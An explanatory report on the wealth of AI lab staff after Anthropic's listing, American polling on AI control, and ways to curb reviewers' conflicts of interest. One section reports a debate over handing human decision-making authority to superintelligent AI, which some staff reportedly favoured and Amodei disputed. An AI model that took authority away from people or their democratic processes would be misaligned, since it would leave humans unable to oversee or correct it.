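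Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say Anthropic also has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could restrain the company's use of the Public Benefit Fund through the directors it elects, but two of its four trustees run nonprofits that depend on outside funding. Lichtenberg identifies them as Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security. There is no sign that either organisation has received or sought money from the fund. If either received money, a trustee's employer would gain from a decision by directors the trustee had helped choose.

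Gifts can also win goodwill from people in power. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. The money would benefit children whatever the donor's motive, but it would also please an administration that had spent much of the year in conflict with Anthropic. The founder could also count the gift towards their 80%.

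## Who does the public think controls AI?

Decisions about how to build AI affect everyone, but few Americans think the people making them represent their interests. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether AI development is "led by people or organizations that represent your interests". Only 5% said it was, 47% said it wasn't, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. A year earlier, 5% had also said yes, but 37% had said no and 54% hadn't known enough to say. Almost none of those who made up their minds over the year seem to have decided in favour of AI's leaders.

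American pollsters rarely ask directly who controls AI. In June 2025, Pew instead asked Americans how much control they felt they had over whether AI was used in their own lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57% felt they had little or no control, and 61% wanted more.

### The technology, the companies and the money

People may dislike AI itself, the companies that make it or the fortunes that come from it, and answers to a single poll question can reflect all three. The technology is unpopular. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% had little or no trust in AI. Neither question mentions a company or anyone's wealth.

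Companies do about as badly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The share was the same in August 2024, although lab staff became much richer in between. Over the same period, lack of confidence rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Anger about AI fortunes would not easily explain the fall among Republicans, who may have warmed to an industry that a Republican president supports.

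Pew's question covers every company that develops or uses AI, so someone who distrusts her bank's chatbot could count as distrustful without having an opinion about OpenAI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is even less specific to the labs, because it concerns businesses in general. In results published in July, 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

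A different Gallup survey helps to separate confidence in technology companies from confidence in other big companies. Every June, Gallup reads people a list of institutions and asks how much confidence they have in each. The table shows the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot". The latest figures, from Gallup (2026), come from 1,001 adults.

| June of | Large technology companies | Big business |
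|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 19% |
| 2022 | 26% | 14% |
| 2024 | 27% | 16% |
| 2025 | 24% | 15% |
| 2026 | 20% | 17% |

Confidence in technology companies has fallen 12 points since 2020, while confidence in big business has hardly changed. Half of that fall came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

Resentment of the rich doesn't explain it well either. In 2026, 18% of people in households earning under $50,000 had confidence in large technology companies, compared with 20% in households earning $100,000 or more. Confidence differed far more by party, at 29% among Republicans and 13% among Democrats. But these subgroups are small, and people in a household earning $120,000 may resent billionaires as much as poorer people do.

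Suspicion of big companies also has a long history. According to Axios' *Near-record share of Americans see big business as greatest threat to U.S* (2026), the share of Americans who see big business as the country's biggest threat is close to the high it reached during the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, though more still name big government.

All these polls came before Anthropic's listing, and none asked about the wealth of lab staff. The closest is a July survey on who should gain from AI, which found 69% support for making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). This is better evidence that Americans want part of the gains than that they dislike the rich, because people can want free shares without resenting those who already have them. In Pew's February survey, only 23% thought AI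 would affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years, and 31% thought it would be for the worse.

### Who should be in charge

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, and 65% said too little. The center's figure for June and July was 68%. When it asked who should lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, while a third weren't sure.

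But Americans also doubt the government. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than for companies. Labow reported that 39% of the 2,140 adults in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, complained in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) that the president was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

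The public may find outside experts more acceptable than either. Gallup found that a majority supports having independent experts test AI. It did the research with a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

An advocacy group that Alex Bores started after losing his congressional primary in June commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties said the American public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. Offering billionaires as the alternative makes that answer easy to give. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so many of them may not do much to get that say.

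People in many other countries are more positive. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who don't. Net trust in AI averages about 50 points in Africa, South America and Asia, and trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose over the past year in nearly every country covered. Distrust is mostly limited to rich English-speaking countries. Only one of these countries has thousands of AI multimillionaires, so their wealth is probably not the main cause of the distrust, although Britons and Australians read the same news about them. Trust in a brand is also a poor measure of trust in its owner, since someone may rely on ChatGPT every day and still think OpenAI has too much power.

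In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The medians were lower for the United States (37%) and China (27%), the two countries that build most frontier AI.

### Reactions to Anthropic's listing

On the day Anthropic listed, Steven Rattner, an investor who once led President Obama's task force on the car industry, posted a chart comparing the wealth Anthropic's founders and employees held in the company with the net worth of the poorest third of American households. According to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026), the roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the closing price, while the households, about 45 million in total, had a combined net worth of $432 billion.

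The comparison stopped being true the next day, when a lower share price cut the stakes to about $390 billion. At the December 3 price, they were worth about $530 billion. The total also included the founders' shares and many unvested awards. The second bar, $432 billion, comes to only $9,600 per family, partly because debts cancel out much of what these families own.

Fore collected some of the criticism. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, wanted to change the tax code to stop a few people from keeping so much of the wealth. Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam America called the concentration of wealth "obviously jarring" and said the rich were gaining "at the expense of everyone else". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* (2026) quoted one observer's sarcastic promise that "trickle-down economics will save the day".

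Ivanhoe's claim is more disputable. A rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't by itself take money from a poor family, and investors usually answer that new companies create new wealth. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, called the listing a "staggeringly large wealth creation event". He also disclosed that he had bought shares on the first day and that they fell on the second.

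In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus supported this answer by estimating that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while consumers got nearly all the rest through better and cheaper products. But his data end in 2001, and an average gain for consumers does little for someone who loses her job. If AI replaces workers on a much larger scale than earlier technologies did, Ivanhoe could be right.

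According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), people who own no AI stocks still bear some of the risk of an AI downturn, which could hurt their jobs and retirement savings. Anthropic's staff would lose more dollars in a crash, but many of them would still be rich.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that ordinary people have influence in a democracy partly because the economy needs their work, and that they could lose this influence if AI did the work instead. Fore reports his comparison with John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate whose fortune reached about 2% of American GDP, a share that would be roughly $600 billion today. Elon Musk's $900 billion is well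 above that, while the combined wealth of everyone at Anthropic was below it on the first day of trading.

Amodei wrote that the people leading the AI boom should be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power". Anthropic has answered its critics mainly on wealth, through the founders' pledges, the matching of staff donations and the Public Benefit Fund. The founders have done much less to give away power, since the pledges leave their voting majority intact.

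### The argument over superintelligent AI

Six days after the listing, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions, and she did not say how many of the company's 5,300 employees agreed.

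Supporters of this view often use self-driving cars as their first example. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less. Likewise, if AI later becomes better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, keeping humans in control would lead to more deaths. Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Accident statistics also can't show what a society should aim for or who should decide when people disagree, only which driver crashes less often.

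Mills supported her account with Amodei's past remarks. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if AI would make better decisions. An old Anthropic slide disclosed in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

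Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected a handover thought it was good. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, so their statements are imperfect evidence of what its staff believe.

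Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he opposed handing government over to AI but often favoured letting it do a specific job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

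The denial and the original report are mostly compatible. Amodei was speaking for himself and about government, while Mills had described what some employees thought about "some decision-making power". Most of Amodei's earlier remarks also fit his distinction between governing and doing a job, but the one about distributing an economy's resources does not, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that his reply did not address those remarks.

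Most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI tool had proved more accurate. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% of respondents wanted both in that case, while 14% would rely on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

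Newspapers don't normally report what a few thousand employees privately believe about the distant future. But many people expect Anthropic to face these questions first, because it leads the field. Its staff also train Claude, so their opinions about human control could affect how the model behaves, although a spokesperson said the company trains it not to undermine human oversight. The public can't vote on these decisions or watch them being made, so the beliefs of the people making them are one of the few clues it has. The listing had also just made those people well known for their wealth.

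Rivals could also use the story to present themselves as defenders of human control. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. Some AI leaders complained privately that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a political backlash.

### Does wealth make a warning less believable?

A lab employee with $10 million in shares invites suspicion whatever she says about AI risk. She may warn that AI is dangerous in order to advertise how powerful her employer's models are or to get rules that favor the company, and she may call the models safe in order to protect the value of her shares.

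No published experiment seems to have tested how the wealth of AI lab staff affects people's trust in them. Studies of other speakers suggest that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students a statement about the power of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

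A financial stake also makes good news less convincing. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high for trials funded by a drug company as for trials funded by the government. The doctors discounted well-designed industry trials as well as weak ones, so this kind of suspicion can lead people to give sound evidence too little weight.

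Speakers' behavior may affect their credibility as much as what they own. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found that people considered climate researchers less credible if they used a lot of energy themselves. Someone who warns about AI while building it is in a similar position. In a 2019 follow-up, researchers who had cut their energy use regained much of their credibility, which suggests that people may take a warning more seriously from a former lab employee than from a current one.

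A small calculation shows how much a stake ought to matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then an employee warns that it is. The chance becomes

0.1 × D / (0.1 × D + 0.9 × F)

where D is the probability that she would warn if the model were dangerous and F is the probability that she would warn if it were not. The values of D and F below are invented.

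| Employee | D | F | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Loses money by warning | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |
| Gains money by warning | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1% |

If an employee would lose money by warning, her warnings should be more believable than a neutral employee's, and her reassurances less believable. The reverse is true of someone who profits from alarm. An employee's wealth affects her credibility only if it changes how likely she is to speak.

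The dispute about marketing therefore depends on whether warnings raise or lower the value of a lab's shares. Some warnings probably raise it. Mills mentions models that some employees at the top labs consider too powerful ever to release, which an investor could easily take as good news about the technology. OpenAI got a lot of attention in 2019 by holding back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous.

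Warnings can also hurt a company's business. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most capable models until it was satisfied with the company's safety plans. And if fear sold shares, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to emphasise the danger in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz thought the company had played it down. Fear might still help to sell AI to governments or win support for favourable laws, so this is evidence only against the version of the marketing theory in which fear attracts investors.

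Readers can judge a warning better by its content than by the speaker's wealth. A general warning about AI could be good marketing, but a report that a particular model failed a test could not, and neither could resigning and losing unvested shares. However, readers seldom know what a speaker stands to gain or lose, and few investors disclose their own AI shares when they dismiss such warnings.

Public opinion on the speed of AI barely changed after VandeHei and Allen and others reported lab insiders' warnings in early September. In AP-NORC's poll later that month, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 63% in Pew's survey in February. The pollsters worded the question differently, which could have hidden a small shift. Most people open to the warnings may already have agreed with them.

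## What could reduce the conflicts of interest?

The simplest remedy is to use something other than the lab's own shares to pay the people who approve releases. A lab could do this without anyone's permission. Most other proposals act less directly or need a law. Governments have tried several of them since the 2008 financial crisis, mainly on bankers, with mixed results.

### Paying release reviewers in a broad fund

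Take a reviewer with $10 million in her lab's shares, who would lose $500,000 if a delay for more testing cut the lab's value by 5%. Now suppose the lab had paid her in a fund that owns thousands of companies, and that the lab makes up 1% of it. The same delay would cost her

$10 million × 1% × 5% = $5,000

or less, because the fund also owns rivals that might pick up the lab's customers.

A broad fund works less well when the bad news is about AI in general, because chipmakers and cloud companies make up a large part of the American stock market. If AI companies were 30% of her fund and an alarming test result cut their value by 10%, she would lose $300,000. Holding cash or a fund without AI companies would avoid most of that loss.

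Some evidence from medicine suggests that spreading a financial interest across competing companies reduces bias. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined how outside experts voted when they advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. For experts with financial ties only to the drug's maker, the odds of voting for the drug were about 1.5 times those for experts with no ties. Experts with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias. Companies may seek out consultants who already like their products, so the ties may not have caused all of the difference.

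US rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Sam Altman, who ordinarily makes or delegates OpenAI's release decisions, had no shares in the company as of February 2026. But he still has his position and reputation at stake, and he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, so changing his pay would not remove those interests.

The main drawback is that reviewers would miss the gains their colleagues make. A grant of Anthropic shares from December 2025 had grown up to sixfold by the listing. If a reviewer had instead received $1 million in a fund that rose 15%, she would have $1.15 million, while an engineer granted $1 million in shares would have up to $6 million. Good reviewers might move to other jobs in the same company. To make up for this, a lab could offer reviewers more at the start. An extra $1 million a year for each of 50 reviewers would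 cost $50 million a year, at a company whose stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in half a year.

Replacing shares that staff already own is harder. A Californian in the top tax brackets who sold them would owe about 37% of the gain in tax, and the lock-up currently prevents most sales. Federal officials who have to sell shares can often postpone the tax, and Congress could offer lab reviewers the same relief. No lab could afford to buy out a founder with $25 billion in shares, so founders would have to leave the decision to someone else.

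### Waiting longer, and giving pay back

Under deferral, employees must wait years after doing the work to receive part of their pay, or to sell shares they were paid in. It is meant to stop people from profiting from a decision before any harm appears. Ordinary vesting also delays pay, but it rewards staying at the company, and employees keep vested shares even if a model they approved later does serious damage. Deferral therefore usually comes with a rule that cancels unpaid awards after a failure, or with a clawback, which recovers money already paid.

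Suppose the lab holds back half of the reviewer's $10 million for five years, and she loses that half if a model she approved causes serious harm that she should have foreseen. Suppose also that the harm falls on outsiders and leaves the share price unchanged. If she is paid in the lab's shares, a delay makes financial sense for her only if it reduces the chance of such a failure by more than

$500,000 / $5 million = 10 percentage points

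If she is paid in the broad fund, the figure is $5,000 divided by $5 million, or 0.1 percentage points. A clawback is therefore much more useful once the reviewer no longer has a stake in the share price.

Companies have clawed back large amounts of executive pay. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board recovered or cancelled more than $130 million of pay from two former executives. Companies listed in the United States must also recover some executive pay if they have to correct their financial statements, a rule that has applied to Anthropic since its listing. But the rule covers only executives' pay that depends on financial results, and a dangerous model wouldn't trigger it.

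A reviewer who would lose $5 million to a clawback if a safety failure came to light has a strong reason to hide it. Her contract could let her keep the money if she reports the problem promptly, though she would have to trust that promise. Clawbacks also give a company power over its critics. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which threatened the vested equity of people who spoke out, are a good reason to let an independent panel decide what counts as a safety failure and to bar clawbacks over anything an employee says in public.

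### What happened to bankers' pay

Before 2008, many bankers earned bonuses on short-term profits and kept them when losses came later. The first international response was FSF (2009), published by the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities that became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) the same month. FSF (2009) recommended that the timing of pay reflect how long risks take to appear, and that banks pay risk-control staff independently of the businesses they oversee. The second recommendation applies well to a lab's safety testers.

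The detailed standards in FSB (2009) said banks should defer 40% to 60% of the variable pay of senior executives and major risk-takers for at least three years. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or something similar, and banks should take back unvested pay after bad results. Staff should also promise not to hedge, for example by buying insurance against a fall in their pay. A lab that deferred its reviewers' shares would need the same promise. But the advice to pay in shares suits a lab's reviewers badly. It was meant to make bankers care about their bank's long-term value, and much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people outside the lab.

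Britain went further than the FSB asked. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that by 2021 British bankers had to wait three to seven years for deferred bonuses, and banks could claw bonuses back for seven to ten years. The rules covered 1,746 people at Barclays alone. At a lab, an equivalent rule might cover only the few dozen people who test models and approve releases.

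Britain then loosened the rules in October 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, cut the minimum deferral period for bonuses to four years for everyone covered. The highest-paid senior managers had previously waited up to eight years, including the time they had to hold shares after receiving them, according to PRA (2025). The regulators wanted British banks to compete better for staff. PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years, but less than half within three. Banks can still claw back bonuses for the roughly 30% discovered after the minimum deferral period. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, so a lab would have to guess how long to defer pay.

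The evidence that such rules reduce risk is modest. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) found that after the 2010 pay code, British banks' contribution to risk in the financial system rose less than other British companies' did. Regulators were also making banks hold more capital in those years, so the pay rules may not explain the whole difference. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016), an earlier draft of the paper, covering 2,470 executives at 532 companies, reported that affected banks' shares rose 5% around the announcement of the stricter rules, which suggests that investors didn't expect the rules to ruin the banks.

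Banks in other countries also changed how they paid their chief executives. *How post-crisis regulation has affected bank CEO compensation* (2017) found that where the FSB's rules became law, chief executives' pay depended less on short-term profit and more on risk. This is good evidence that rules can change pay contracts, but it doesn't show that the banks became safer.

Banks also found ways to offset the rules. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), of the Bank of England, studied six large British banks between 2014 and 2019. When regulators lengthened deferral for some senior staff, total pay for those staff rose more than it did for their colleagues, which suggests that banks compensated them for waiting. However, the affected staff were more senior, which could explain part of the difference. They also studied the European Union's 2014 cap on bonuses. Bankers close to the limit received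 faster rises in fixed pay instead, and the cap didn't clearly reduce their total pay.

Hoffmann and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why this might happen. If shareholders want employees to take risks, they can change any parts of the contract that the rules don't cover. In the model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only when employees have lucrative offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always backfires. Lab staff have such offers, so moderate deferral might work better on them than on most people. But Hoffmann and colleagues would rather use capital rules to make shareholders bear more of the losses. The nearest equivalent for a lab is legal liability for the harm its models cause.

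Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act told six US agencies to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk at financial companies with at least $1 billion in assets, but they never finished the rule. They had until April 21, 2011, and attempts in 2011 and 2016 failed, according to American Banker's *GAO*. Four of the agencies tried again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve and the SEC, but Troutman (2024), a law firm's account, explains that all six must propose the rule before it can proceed. It quotes the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, as wanting first "to understand the problem we’re solving".

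The FDIC, one of the four agencies, withdrew the executive pay proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay*, 2025). By September, the rule had moved to the agencies' long-term agenda (Dunshee, *Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025). A financial crisis that cost millions of people their jobs didn't produce this rule in 15 years, so a similar rule for AI labs looks unlikely without a disaster. Congress would do better to have a single agency write it.

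### Bonuses tied to safety

A lab could also reward safety directly. Microsoft tried something similar after hackers used a flaw in its systems to read American officials' email in 2023. From July 2024, cybersecurity counted for a third of the individual part of its senior leaders' bonuses. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79 million, mostly because of shares. Shares could outweigh a lab's safety bonus too. If the reviewer could earn $100,000 for good safety work, the delay would still cost her $500,000 through her shares.

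A badly chosen measure can also reward the wrong thing. In 2010 an explosion on the oil rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, told shareholders that the year had been its best for safety, judged by the frequency and potential severity of accidents, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. A lab that paid staff bonuses for having few incidents would also encourage them not to report incidents.

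Paying testers for serious flaws they find would avoid that problem. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay outsiders who find ways around their models' safeguards. Testers might exaggerate small flaws to earn more, so someone independent would have to judge how serious each one is.

### Disclosing a conflict or stepping aside

At almost no cost, a lab could disclose in each safety report how much of the lab's stock the report's signers own. But Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

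In one experiment, students estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. The advisers suggested $16.48 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates, $20.16 when they secretly earned more for high estimates, and $24.16 when they earned more for high estimates and the estimators knew it. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than when the conflict was secret.

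Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, both because they expect people to discount what they say and because they feel free to be biased once they have given a warning. A tester who has disclosed her $10 million could feel more comfortable calling a doubtful model safe, and a reader wouldn't know how much to discount her view. But a tester has a professional reputation to lose, unlike the students in the study, who were advising strangers about coins.

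Disclosure seems to work better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and advisers who would have to disclose one were more likely to avoid it. If a lab published its reviewers' holdings, more of them might therefore accept an offer to replace those holdings with a broad fund.

Recusal, which means that a person with a conflict takes no part in the decision, may change fewer decisions than one would expect. In a 2006 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding every expert with a conflict would not have changed the overall result of any vote they studied at FDA advisory meetings. But most of those committees had plenty of members without a conflict. At a lab, nearly everyone owns shares, so recusal would leave almost nobody who knows the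 model well to make the decision.

A lab could instead give the final decision on a release to a small group of reviewers paid in units of a fund and directors who own no shares in the lab, while staff who own shares supply the evidence. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, though it doesn't make the routine release decisions. The group would be slower than the people who built the model and would know less about it. It could also miss a problem that the staff left out of the evidence, so it would need the right to order its own tests.

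### What one lab could do alone

Recusal, disclosure, fund-based pay for reviewers, and a clawback with an independent panel need no new law. If they apply to only a few dozen people, even a lab with aggressive rivals can adopt them. Deferring the shares of all 5,300 employees at Anthropic would be much riskier, because a competitor could offer the same people stock they can sell next year. In 2009, the Financial Stability Forum warned that banks that changed their pay practices on their own would eventually have to copy their competitors again.

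Labs can't easily solve this by agreeing on pay among themselves, because American competition law forbids employers from fixing wages together. Apple, Google and two other companies paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's staff. A regulator could impose the same rule on every lab in its country, though labs elsewhere might still be free to offer more.

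An industry-wide limit on pay might even save the labs money. Britain scrapped its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, while the European Union kept its own. The total pay of top managers at British banks then rose by about 17% compared with banks in the European Union, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025). The British banks' share prices did not benefit, perhaps because the banks were bidding harder against each other for the same people. Their credit risk didn't rise significantly, but they borrowed more relative to their size and became more exposed to swings in the whole market. Shareholders in AI labs might therefore welcome limits on pay, even though the labs' staff would hate them.

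### Testers outside the labs

Paying public testers more would make governments less dependent on what labs choose to tell them. Congress let the SEC pay above the normal federal scale in 2002, after the agency had struggled to keep staff. A hundred AI testers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or five times CAISI's budget. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing and infrastructure in early 2026, so a fee on the labs could easily cover it. But fees from the industries it regulates provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, and some doctors think the drug companies' share makes the agency too eager to approve drugs. That objection would be weaker if Congress set the fee and no lab could withhold it. Even $500,000 wouldn't match a lab's stock awards, so governments would still depend on people who want to do public work.

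Longer cooling-off periods would reduce testers' temptation to please a future employer. Since 2005, senior American bank examiners have had to wait a year before joining a bank they examined. The same rule for AI testers would discourage some good applicants, because a lab job is one of the best jobs a public tester can move to. The government could pay testers during the wait, as Google DeepMind reportedly does for departing staff it bars from joining rivals. At CAISI's top advertised salary, a year's pay would cost less than $200,000 per person.

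Governments could also ban their AI officials from owning any lab's shares, instead of letting each official sell, step aside or seek a waiver. A tester with Anthropic shares has a conflict even when she tests an OpenAI model, because a harsh report could send customers to Anthropic. The FDA bans many of its staff from owning shares in the companies it regulates. The Federal Reserve barred its senior officials from buying individual shares after two of its regional presidents left in 2021 amid criticism of their trading. A ban would keep many former lab employees, the people governments most need, out of these jobs until their lock-ups end and they can sell. Until then, they could do government work that affects no particular company.

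### Paying people who report dangers

Cash rewards would offset some of what a whistleblower loses. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to more than $1 million in sanctions, and it has paid out over $2 billion since 2012. The AI whistleblower bill in Congress would protect people who report dangers but wouldn't pay them.

Copying the SEC's formula for whistleblower rewards wouldn't help much with AI. The largest fine under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $900,000. By comparison, Anthropic's unvested stock units averaged about $16 million per employee at the offer price. A law could instead pay a fixed sum from a public fund, which would also cover people who report dangers that don't involve breaking a law.

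Opponents of rewards fear that they will attract many weak claims and that people will go to the government before giving their employer a chance to fix the problem. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied fraud against the American government. Where courts made rewards more generous, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and a larger share ended in a settlement, so the extra cases were not mostly worthless. Reports about AI could be harder to evaluate, because experts disagree about what is dangerous. A fund could reduce both problems by paying only after independent experts confirm the danger, and by paying more to people who raised it inside the lab first.

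### Public ownership

Public stakes in AI companies would do more to spread the gains from AI than to change how lab staff judge risk. Governments already own parts of many companies. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and the Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. If a public fund owned half of Anthropic, citizens would share in its gains, but the company's reviewers would still hold their own shares.

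A government that owns half of a lab also loses money when its regulators delay a model. Take again the $1 trillion lab whose ruin would do another $19 trillion of damage to the public, and the delay that would cost its shareholders $50 billion. With half of the shares, the public should want the delay if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than

$25 billion / $19.5 trillion ≈ 0.13%

Private shareholders would need a reduction of 5%, so a government that counted all the harm to its citizens would still be far more careful than private owners. But officials might look mostly at the value of the fund, which they can see every day. Until 2010, one American agency both collected billions of dollars a year from offshore oil and regulated the safety of the rigs. The government split it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. A public AI fund would likewise need managers with no say over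 the testing agency.

### California's billionaire tax

Wealth taxes are meant to reduce the political power of large fortunes. California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. It would have covered most kinds of wealth, including ownership of companies, according to Kaplow (2026), in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. The healthcare union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 5% tax on them would have been roughly $1 billion. An employee with $44 million would have paid nothing. Even if the tax had applied to her, she would have kept 95% of her shares, so she would still have had nearly as much reason to dislike a delay.

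California voters rejected the billionaire tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in November 2026. Its opponents spent $378 million (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*), nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on that year's congressional races. The donors included Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). Opposition from the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the California Teachers Association was also an obstacle.

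The most serious objection was that billionaires would leave California, which relies heavily on the rich for revenue, and the state would lose their future income tax. The measure applied to people who had lived in California on January 1, 2026, so they could not have avoided it by leaving after the vote, but it could still have driven away people who expected another such tax. Income taxes on the rich did better with voters that year. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and California's extended an existing tax on incomes above $371,000. Such taxes apply to lab staff, whose stock units count as income when they receive the shares, but not to the gains of founders who never sell.

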